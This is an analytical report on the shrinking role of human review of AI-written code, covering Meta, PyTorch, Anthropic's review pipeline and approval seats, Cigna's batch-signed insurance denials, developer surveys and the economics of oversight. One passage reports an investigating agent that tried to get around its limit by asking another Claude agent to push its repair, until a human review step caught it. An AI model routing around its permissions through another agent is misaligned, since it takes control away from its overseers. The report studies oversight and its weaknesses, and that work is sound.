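Other projects have adopted automatic approval without waiting for a trial. In May 2026 PyTorch (2026), an open-source project for building AI systems, announced plans for its own version of RADAR, citing the system's good results inside Meta. It limited automatic approval to changes by maintainers who already have the right to approve edits to the same files, and said the aim was to remove friction without lowering its standards. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system was in use by November under the name GreenLight, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and the software company Sonar describe similar methods in which people still review risky changes. Meta's results are weak evidence for GreenLight because RADAR excludes open-source code.

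## Anthropic: minimising human review time per code change

Meta picks out the code changes that look safest and lets them skip review. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, treats its engineers' time as the scarce resource and tries to minimise how much of it goes to reviewing each change. Anthropic sells the tools it uses for this, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that they work.

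Anthropic has a lot of code to review. According to its paper *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and in that quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) reports that the number of changes landing each day in the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

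If a colleague spent ten minutes on each change, May's volume would take about 420 hours a day, or 52 people doing nothing else. September's would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people. Reviewers were already delaying the work before this increase. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the company's new constraint and cites Amdahl's law, by which the slowest remaining step limits the speed of a process after another step is sped up.

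### At most one person per change

The most detailed account of code review at Anthropic comes from the team that makes Claude Code, a tool for programming with Claude. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's own code. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for them. It also wants no increase in reverts or incidents, because repairing faults could use up the time saved on review.

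This resembles the aim of Dodge and Romig's sampling tables, which gave a fixed level of protection for the least inspection. But the team's limit is its previous revert and incident rates, and the number of faults can increase even if those rates don't. If the incident rate per change stays the same while changes become twelve times as frequent, as they did in the main repository, users get twelve times as many incidents.

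Letting the author be the only person involved is a significant departure from ordinary code review, in which one person writes a change and another reads it. At Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration saw an apparent conflict of interest when staff inspected their own work. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because an author who had Claude write the code can still read it as a reviewer would. But the author also wants to finish the task, and may not have read the final version. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent commonly handles problems that arise after a change is submitted. When a reviewer finds a fault, for example, the agent may have updated the change before the author returns. If the author then approves the change without reading the update, the review of that part is nominal.

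### From first test to rollback

Wang and colleagues describe a series of checks, in this order:

1. Before submitting a change, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reads the change without the first agent's working history.
2. After submission, fixed automatic checks test the program on several platforms. Any failure blocks the change.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. The system ranks the findings that survive by severity.
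4. A separate pass looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either AI review blocks the change.
5. A classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve. Some files always need a person.
6. The automatic checks run again with the change added to the latest version of the code.
7. The change goes out behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users on the "latest" version, then everyone else.
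8. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can turn off the flag, repair the fault with another change or revert the original one.

The votes in the third step can only remove findings. They reduce false alarms for engineers, but they can't recover a bug that every searching agent missed, and they can discard a real one. If the searchers find 80% of bugs and the voters keep 90% of those, the detection rate is 72%. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a critique of the process, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer is Claude and so may share the blind spots of the Claude that wrote the code.

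AI reviewers can also keep finding things to fix. One change, paddo reports, went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The last two steps happen after a change has merged, so they limit the damage from a fault instead of preventing it. They work well for a broken button, which somebody notices and a flag can fix. They help much less if a fault has exposed users' files, because turning off the flag doesn't make the files private again.

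### Which approvals Claude cannot give

In March 2026 Anthropic began offering customers the AI reviewer that it ran on nearly all its own code changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said the tool would not approve changes because that was "still a human call". Seven months later, Wang and colleagues described a tier of changes that do not need human approval. A person still designs the rules and can change them, but the March statement was about approving individual changes.

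Customers can do the same. In November Anthropic released a beta of Claude Ship, a set of review agents. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents it as a response to developers generating code far faster than their teams can review it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, one part of it lets a company set how many "seats" people must fill before a change to a given file can merge. Claude may approve a change where the company allows it, but it cannot fill a seat.

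This protects human review only if the company sets the rules carefully. The documentation warns of several ways in which a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

- The author can take a seat, so a rule that asks for one person does not bring in anyone else.
- With no seats, a change that a bot wrote can merge without any person having looked at it.
- GitHub, the website where many companies keep their code, has its own approval rules. If one of these asks for a single approval, Claude's can satisfy it.
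- A rule that lets Claude approve does not start an AI review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The GitHub case is probably the easiest to overlook, because a company that wrote its approval rule when only people could approve changes may still believe the rule guarantees human review.

According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, and people stay involved in changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automatic checks. The updater and the control files are sensible choices because other safeguards depend on them. A fault in the updater could stop a repair from reaching users, and a change to the control files could switch off a check.

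Other parts of the company are stricter. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, writes that people must approve every change to some codebases. Elsewhere, the company logs the reasons for automated approvals, and people examine a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where they only post comments and leave approval to people until the security team trusts them.

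Clinton also gives an example of a human check that worked. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults and can write a repair but cannot release it. After a model upgrade, this agent, on its own initiative, asked another Claude agent to put a repair into the code. A human review step caught the attempt. The agent had tried to get around a limit on what it could do, but the repair itself may have been good, in which case it would never have led to a revert or an incident.

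### What the AI reviewer finds

Anthropic reported in its March announcement that 54% of changes got substantive review comments, up from 16% before it used the AI reviewer. The old figure suggests that human review at Anthropic was often thin. Customers told the company that their own developers were stretched too, and that many changes got "skims rather than deep reads". Replacing a skim with AI review loses less than replacing a careful reading. But the 54% only measures how many changes got comments, and those comments may not prevent faults.

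The AI reviewer found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Small changes can be dangerous too. A one-line change would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of false alarms could be higher, because busy engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

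An average AI review took about 20 minutes and cost customers $15–25. At $100 an hour, ten minutes of an engineer's time costs about $17, so the AI review was no cheaper than a quick human one. But it saved the time of engineers, who were in short supply.

Anthropic also ran its AI reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website, before they reached users. All of these bugs had got past whatever tests and reviewers the company had at the time, so the result is good evidence for adding AI review to human review. It is much weaker evidence for replacing human review with AI review.

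Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs, and human reviewers catch 80. The AI reviewer finds about seven of the 20 they missed, raising the combined detection rate to 87%. If the company then drops the human reviewers, the AI reviewer would need to find about 73 of the other 80 bugs, or just over 90%, to do as well as people alone. The retrospective can't show whether it would, because it covered only bugs that had already escaped human review.

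The one-third figure could also be too high for new bugs. Clinton writes that the company's review agents can draw on records of past incidents. If the agents had these records during the retrospective, they already had information about some of the bugs they were being tested on.

### Twice the changes and fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang and colleagues open their account with these figures, which come from a different repository than the one with 30,000 changes a day.

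The number of reverts may still have risen. If merged changes doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, reverts rose by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

The result is at least consistent with the team's aim, and it would be hard to explain if cutting human review had caused many obvious faults. But several things changed over the two periods it compares, and the revert share can fall for reasons unrelated to review.

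The share of changes that are reverted can also fall because the mix of changes is different. Suppose that in June the team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20 of them, or 2%. In September it merges 1,000 of the same kind, again with 20 reverts, plus 1,200 trivial ones with four. The revert share has fallen by 45%, to 24 out of 2,200, or 1.1%, although the team has become no better at making or checking changes. AI agents make small clean-up jobs much cheaper, so some shift towards trivial changes is likely.

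Engineers may also have dealt with faults by turning off a flag or making another change to repair them, neither of which is a revert. As agents get faster at writing repairs, reverting becomes less attractive.

Claude was improving as well. *When AI builds itself* reports that many employees considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If Claude made fewer mistakes in September than in June, reverts would have fallen under any system of review. That drop would be just as good for customers, but it would not be evidence for removing reviewers.

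Revert rates for each tier of the classifier would help a little, but the tier with no human review should have the lowest rate anyway because, as at Meta, it contains the safest changes. A randomised trial like the one Meta could run would be better.

Clinton cites a result from Intercom, a customer service software company, that avoids the problem with shares because it measures total downtime. Intercom approves 19% of its changes automatically. It doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. This is also a before-and-after comparison, and people still approved about four-fifths of the changes.

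### Faults that cause no revert

Engineers revert a change when someone notices it has caused trouble. A team that makes many changes quickly gets good statistics on faults that appear within hours. By the rule of three, 30,000 changes without such a fault would put their rate below one in 10,000.

Slow faults may not show up in the months the team measures. Anthropic gives an example from TrueNAS, which makes open-source storage software. A change to its code had counted as a success, although it introduced a bug that silently wiped stored encryption keys at every synchronisation. The AI reviewer found the bug later, while checking a change to neighbouring encryption code.

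Security flaws often behave like this because they do no harm until an attacker finds them. Clinton reports that Claude helped find and fix more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and *When AI builds itself* says that a later model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important systems within weeks. A developer who judged these programs by reverts would have counted most of the flawed changes as good. These discoveries are also the best evidence that AI reviewers can find slow faults that people miss.

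If AI reviewers were worse than humans at catching faults that surface slowly, reverts and incidents would not reveal it. Suppose 10,000 changes contain 100 faults that surface quickly and ten that surface slowly, and human reviewers catch 60% of each kind. An AI reviewer replaces them and catches 80% of the quick faults but only 20% of the slow ones.

| | Quick faults that escape | Slow faults that escape |
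|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 40 | 4 |
| AI reviewer | 20 | 8 |

The team sees its reverts fall by half, but the number of hidden faults doubles. If a slow fault costs more than five times as much as a quick one, the new system is worse. These detection rates are invented, but Clinton writes that the vulnerabilities that survive Anthropic's earlier checks are among the subtlest and hardest to catch.

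These measures also miss poor design. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Reverts measure only whether it works. A badly organised program may run without trouble for a year and then slow every later change.

Some faults in an AI developer's code could also affect the safety of its models. If a change makes a safety test miss certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, nothing crashes and the models' scores may even improve, so nobody would have an obvious reason to revert the change.

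According to paddo, the team also turns each incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on these tests. Few companies seem to check their reviewers so systematically. But the test cases are all faults that caused an incident, so the reviewer may get better at finding such faults while nobody measures how well it finds others.

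Planted faults fill this gap. Clinton's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, which measures how well they detect attacks without waiting for a real one. Clinton does not report how many the reviewers caught. Human reviewers' results on the same changes would be just as useful, because the choice is between human and AI review.

### Who still understands the code

Besides finding faults, code review is meant to spread knowledge of the code through the team, as Wang and colleagues note. When a colleague reads each change, at least two people know about it. If the only person involved is an author who had Claude write the code, there may be just one person who partly understands the change, and in the no-person tier there may be nobody who does.

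InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, and says in its headline that practitioners are testing the idea. Most engineers on any large program know only their own part, so the claim is less radical than it sounds. It would be more worrying if a part failed and nobody knew how it worked.

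Some Anthropic employees have described the loss. One, quoted anonymously in the company's *When AI builds itself*, said there are days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other. Claude does them faster, but the employee described each one as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Part of the team's answer is that machines should catch routine mistakes so that people can save their attention for higher-level questions. The team also has an ownership principle, "You land it, you own it". Whoever lands a change must respond when it causes trouble, but they may not understand the code.

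A stronger answer is that engineers can now ask Claude to explain code when they need to. *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access and little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. If this is typical, a team can get by with less shared knowledge than before. Relying on Claude this way is riskier when Claude is unavailable or caused the fault, and an outage at Anthropic could easily involve both.

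Reverts and incidents would show this loss only after it had become serious. The team could measure it earlier by asking engineers to find an old fault in code they nominally own, without Claude, and timing them.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google also has AI write most of its new code, but it describes a larger role for people. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated three-quarters of it, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers reviewed it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

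This figure measures human steering rather than review, so people may review more or less than 88% of Google's changes. An engineer who tells Claude what to build is steering even if nobody reads the result, so Anthropic would not necessarily score much lower. A person may also review some of the 12% of Google's changes that AI made without any steering. Comparing the two companies would require the share of changes that somebody other than the author read before they merged.

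The balance may also be shifting. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's head, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities. That was in late November, weeks after the 88% figure.

OpenAI seems to have published less about its reviews. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. According to InfoQ's article on PyTorch's GreenLight, OpenAI still has people review risky changes. There seem to be no public figures on how many of its changes count as risky or how often the rest fail.

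## Insurance claims and unread code: review in name only

Meta and Anthropic let some code changes merge without human review, and both have rules for choosing which ones. Reviewing in name only is harder to notice than openly skipping review, because a person still signs off on every item. The best-known case comes from American health insurance and involves far simpler software than Claude.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

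In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to company documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same denials would have kept about 76 doctors busy full-time over the same two months.

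Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy, then use medical judgment. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), worked differently:

1. Cigna drew up a list of the diagnoses that justify each test or procedure.
2. After the treatment, software compared the codes on the bill with the list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
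3. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna.
4. The medical director signed the denials electronically in batches. The patient then got a letter, with a doctor's signature, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed without opening the patient's file. One said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

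Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the doctors' monthly totals also suggest that they spent very little time on each claim. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was one patient who received such a letter. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test, although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The case shows that the list could produce a wrong denial that a doctor's signature didn't stop, but not how often this happened.

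### Why careful review did not pay

Alan Muney, who led the team behind PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims without review because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way cost up to a few hundred dollars. Deming's rule for when to inspect is based on the same comparison, which favoured no inspection for small claims.

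PxDx changed the result by making review almost free. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so the denials would save money only if doctors spent very little time on them.

Deming's rule also assumes that whoever decides whether to check pays for the escapes. Here an escape is a wrong denial that nobody corrects, and its cost falls mainly on the patient or the clinic. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients with wrong denials appealed no more often than others, appeals could correct at most 1,500 of the 30,000 errors. Cigna would therefore see few complaints even if the list were quite unreliable.

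The available appeal results are for a different kind of claim, requests for approval before treatment. A later ProPublica article describes a letter to Cigna about these requests from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress. About 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. Rodgers argued that a similar rate for PxDx would mean patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

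### Cigna's defence

In a public statement, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. Patients have already had the treatment, so a denial doesn't keep them from getting it, and most owe nothing extra. Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically. For the rest, the clinic can send a corrected code or appeal. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

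The 94% approval rate shows that PxDx speeds up many payments, but not whether Cigna was right to deny the other 6%. If the same rate held during the two months in ProPublica's report, the system handled about five million claims in that time.

Cigna also says doctors review the claims that fail to match. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* describes this as individual review, with no more than 50 claims sent to a doctor at a time. But Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials.

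If the list is right, a doctor may have little to add, because it takes no medical training to see that a bill for a chemical peel lacks a qualifying diagnosis. Cigna could then have protected patients better by having doctors carefully check the list and a sample of its results than by having them sign 3,000 denials a day. But under the law and in the letters to patients, each signature counted as a medical judgment about one person.

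The most useful missing number is how often doctors refused a denial the software proposed. If 2% of the proposed denials were wrong and doctors caught 80% of those, they would have refused about one in 60 of all proposed denials. A refusal rate near zero would mean either that almost all the proposed denials were correct or that doctors weren't checking them.

### The lawsuits in 2026

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the case raises the question of whether an algorithm, or only a person, can provide the individual review that California law requires.

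In March 2025 the judge dismissed the main claim, for unpaid benefits. Both sides describe the ruling in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). According to Cigna's summary, the patients couldn't point to anything in their insurance plans prohibiting a system like PxDx. The judge let the patients proceed with their claims that Cigna broke its duty under federal law to act in its members' interests and that it broke California's unfair competition law by letting software make medical decisions.

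Cigna argues in court that doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It doesn't claim there that they read the patient's medical history.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. Only one of them still has a claim under California law, the claim that bears most directly on who must make the decision. On 24 August, the two sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They asked for deadlines of 29 October for the patients' request to sue on behalf of everyone affected and January 2027 for Cigna's reply. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. By late August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, but no court had decided whether its doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

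### From code matching to AI

Cigna's PxDx system applied fixed rules, although many people cite Cigna as an example of AI denying care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) even denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna is right that nothing in the system learned from data, but matching codes against a list is a simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

A reviewer can read a fixed list of diagnoses, notice that one is missing, and correct every future decision by adding it. The rules inside a trained model are much harder to read, and its mistakes may depend on details of the individual patient. Review in name only is therefore probably more dangerous with a trained model, because a mistake may be visible only in the individual case.

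There is less public evidence about how closely people review the AI systems that insurers have adopted since. NFP, an insurance consultancy, cites a US Senate committee report that linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay. More denials does not necessarily mean more wrong denials, and an insurer could also increase denials by telling careful reviewers to be strict.

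### How closely developers read AI-written code

Software developers face a similar shortage of reviewing time. In 2026, LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, and 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

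The most quoted result is that 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. This doesn't mean that nobody else reads it, because 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. The answers about understanding are more worrying:

- 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.
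- 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail.
- 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

A reviewer who understands the intent can still catch a change that solves the wrong problem, so the 58% are not all doing nominal review. The 11% come closer to it, since a machine can run the tests without them. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, so most would have no direct way to notice if review stopped working.

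Survey respondents also said who is accountable when one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About half named the person who requested the change, and only 14% named the person who approved it.

Review policies can look stricter than practice. According to an earlier LeadDev report, 57% of organisations require people to review all AI-generated code. When Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, only 48% said they always verify AI code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The surveys asked different people about different stages of development, so the gap suggests, but doesn't establish, that practice falls short of policy.

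*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more independent survey. It drew answers from 2,590 developers at one multinational software company, or 9% of those invited. About 35% said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want to. 47% said this happens more often since AI-assisted programming arrived, and 19% said less often. The volume of code had grown faster than the time to read it, as at Meta, where fewer changes were getting a review within a day. One developer said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

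Some of this shallower reading may be a sensible division of labour. Most respondents said their reviews now focus more on design and intent, and 78% of those asked thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse. But developers who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it.

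Reviewers also have less information for deciding how carefully to read. One developer told Newman and colleagues that they used to review code less rigorously when the coworker who wrote it had a good record. That record is now a poor guide, because a trusted coworker may submit code that an AI agent wrote and that the coworker barely looked at. The military's rules for reduced inspection depended on continuous production for a similar reason.

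### What the records of approvals show

Unlike surveys, which rely on self-reports, records of code changes show what people did, although they can't show whether anyone was paying attention.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analysed 77,949 merged changes in 261 public projects and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code, so it benefits from alarming results. It acknowledges that reviewers may have discussed a change elsewhere. A reviewer can also approve without comment after reading the code carefully and finding nothing wrong.

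Reviewsaur compared silent approvals in the same 41 projects in 2019, 2022 and 2026. It reports that they hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, then rose by 8.4 percentage points by 2026, and it links the rise to AI. But its figures for the three years are 56.6%, 50% and 63.8%, which show a clear fall followed by a larger rise. Part of the recent increase may therefore be a return to the earlier level.

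Reviewsaur also found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the change, only about one for every 150 merged changes. These are the clearest cases of review in name only. The true number of such cases must be higher, because a reviewer can leave a change open for a day and then approve it unread.

Other researchers have compared changes by AI agents with changes by people. The table combines results from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026).

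| | Changes by AI agents | Changes by people |
|---|---|---|
| No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% |
| Merged without human review (average per project) | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| A person took part, among reviewed changes | 42.4% | 47.1% |

People seem to review the agents' changes somewhat less than each other's, though they were already skipping many reviews of each other's work. The speed of merging also suggests less review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that, in a selected set of changes by agents, 57.7% of the merged changes were merged within six minutes. However, the person who merged them may have read the code before submitting it. That reading would count as independent review only if the agent, rather than the person, is considered the author.

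Some evidence suggests that review hasn't become shallower. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of five agents drew more comments than changes by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. More comments could mean closer attention or just more faults to discuss. These records don't establish that people read AI-written code much less carefully than human-written code. The evidence for a decline in depth comes mainly from what reviewers report.

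### Signatures that hid a fault

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other had signed the filing without reading the cases. Looking up any of the invented cases would have exposed the problem.

It is harder to prove in software that nobody read a faulty change. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved one problem but would have broken the usual way people view their email. The team noticed only after the change had merged. The developer didn't say how closely anyone had read it, and a careful reviewer might have missed the fault too.

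*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes approvals at a small financial software company where Manji is the technical lead. In two weeks of October 2026, all 263 changes that people or their agents merged into the main code had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. The agent was passing on Manji's own decision in some of these cases and making the decision itself in others. Nobody recorded which was which, so the records, like those of Boeing's completed inspections, were in order but didn't show whether anyone had looked.

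Even real reviews could lose their effect. An engineer there approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. Both changes merged without the fix because the system treated a conditional approval like any other. Manji doesn't report any harm to customers.

The company's two engineers agreed that reviews had been worth doing when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data, and had added little when they read only the edited lines. In one useful review, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed.

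Overload also affects people who review documents. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang write that someone can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, but an expert needs hours to correct it. Some reviewers told them they sometimes have to "let it go". Tate and Yang warn that if experts resign as a result, the junior staff who replace them may trust AI more and sign off faster.

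### Laws that require a human reviewer

Older insurance laws already required more than a signature. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. But these laws don't specify how much a reviewer must read, which leaves a court to decide years later.

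California passed a more specific law in 2024, SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025. It bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing that its system only matches codes. A reviewer who never sees the medical history would have trouble complying. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no daily limit on cases per reviewer.

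Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles set no minimum time for review either. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately.

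The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, but doesn't specifically mention private insurers' decisions on claims or ordinary programming. Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether companies must already comply depends on that postponement.

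Both laws therefore require competence but don't regulate the time spent on each decision, whereas an American rule limits each reviewer to 100 cervical smears a day. A limit on volume is crude, but auditors can check it using records insurers already keep. At five minutes a claim, a doctor could review 96 in an eight-hour day. One Cigna medical director averaged 3,000 a day, about 31 times as many.

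A limit can't make a doctor pay attention, so a regulator would also need to plant some claims wrongly marked for denial and count how many the doctors catch.

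## What factory experience predicts for AI output

Cigna's doctors and overloaded programmers both had reason to stop reading closely, because careful review took more time than anyone would reward. Recent economic models suggest that this problem will get worse as AI improves. Factories reduced inspection safely, but under conditions that AI output only partly meets.

### Why better AI leads to less review

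Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI systems take over more and more tasks (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In a simplified version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

A company automates a task when automation costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to verify the result when the cost of verification fits its budget for checking.

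Computing power appears only in the first formula, so as it grows, automation gets cheaper but verification does not. More tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that uses the unchecked output keeps the gains and passes part of the risk to other people, which is why Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment "privately rational".

Suppose verification costs $10 for each day until the outcome is known, and a company's budget is $100. The company can verify only tasks whose outcomes appear within ten days. Doubling the computing power doesn't change this limit, but losing expertise lowers it. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks, and AI takes those tasks first. If the experts' experience falls by half and their wage stays the same, the limit drops to five days. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a substitute for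 the routine tasks.

This theory has not been tested directly, and the formula for verification is debatable. The formula counts the whole wait as a burden on the reviewer, not just the hours spent checking, because whoever approves the work is responsible until the outcome is known. But many reviewers never face any consequences for what they approve, so the wait is no burden to them.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that people must inspect at least a fixed share of the output. Better AI can reduce this share, but human checking still grows in proportion to the output unless tests or proofs can show whether the output is correct.

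Factories also reduce inspection by sampling. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), a blog post that applies the standard sampling tables to AI agents, points out that a lot of 500 items might need a sample of 50, while a lot of 3,200 needs only 125. A factory with a stable process can therefore increase its output without adding inspectors at the same rate. Whether a company can do the same with AI output depends mainly on how stable that output is.

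### The price of vigilance

Companies that keep human review also have to get people to do it properly. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the American business school Wharton, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who work there. They found that motivating people to check an AI system costs more as its errors become rarer, because careful review then rarely makes a difference. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the cost "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

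Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Suppose a company pays a reviewer a fixed amount for every item that is correct in the end. The reviewer can catch half of the AI's errors with effort worth $1.25 per item, or all of them with effort worth $5, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last (the cost is $5 times the square of the detection rate). To make it worthwhile to catch half, the company has to pay these amounts:

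| AI's error rate | Payment per correct item |
|---|---|
| 10% | $50 |
| 1% | $500 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 |

The reviewer collects this money for nearly every item, because nearly every item is correct anyway. Yin and colleagues show that more complicated payment schemes may cost less, but the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Their proof covers only payments that depend on whether the finished item is correct. A finder's fee for each AI error would avoid the problem, at least on average. With a 1% error rate, a $500 fee gives the reviewer in the example the same incentive and costs the company only $2.50 per item. But at 0.1% the fee would have to be $5,000, and the reviewer would earn it about once in 2,000 items, an irregular income that few people would want.

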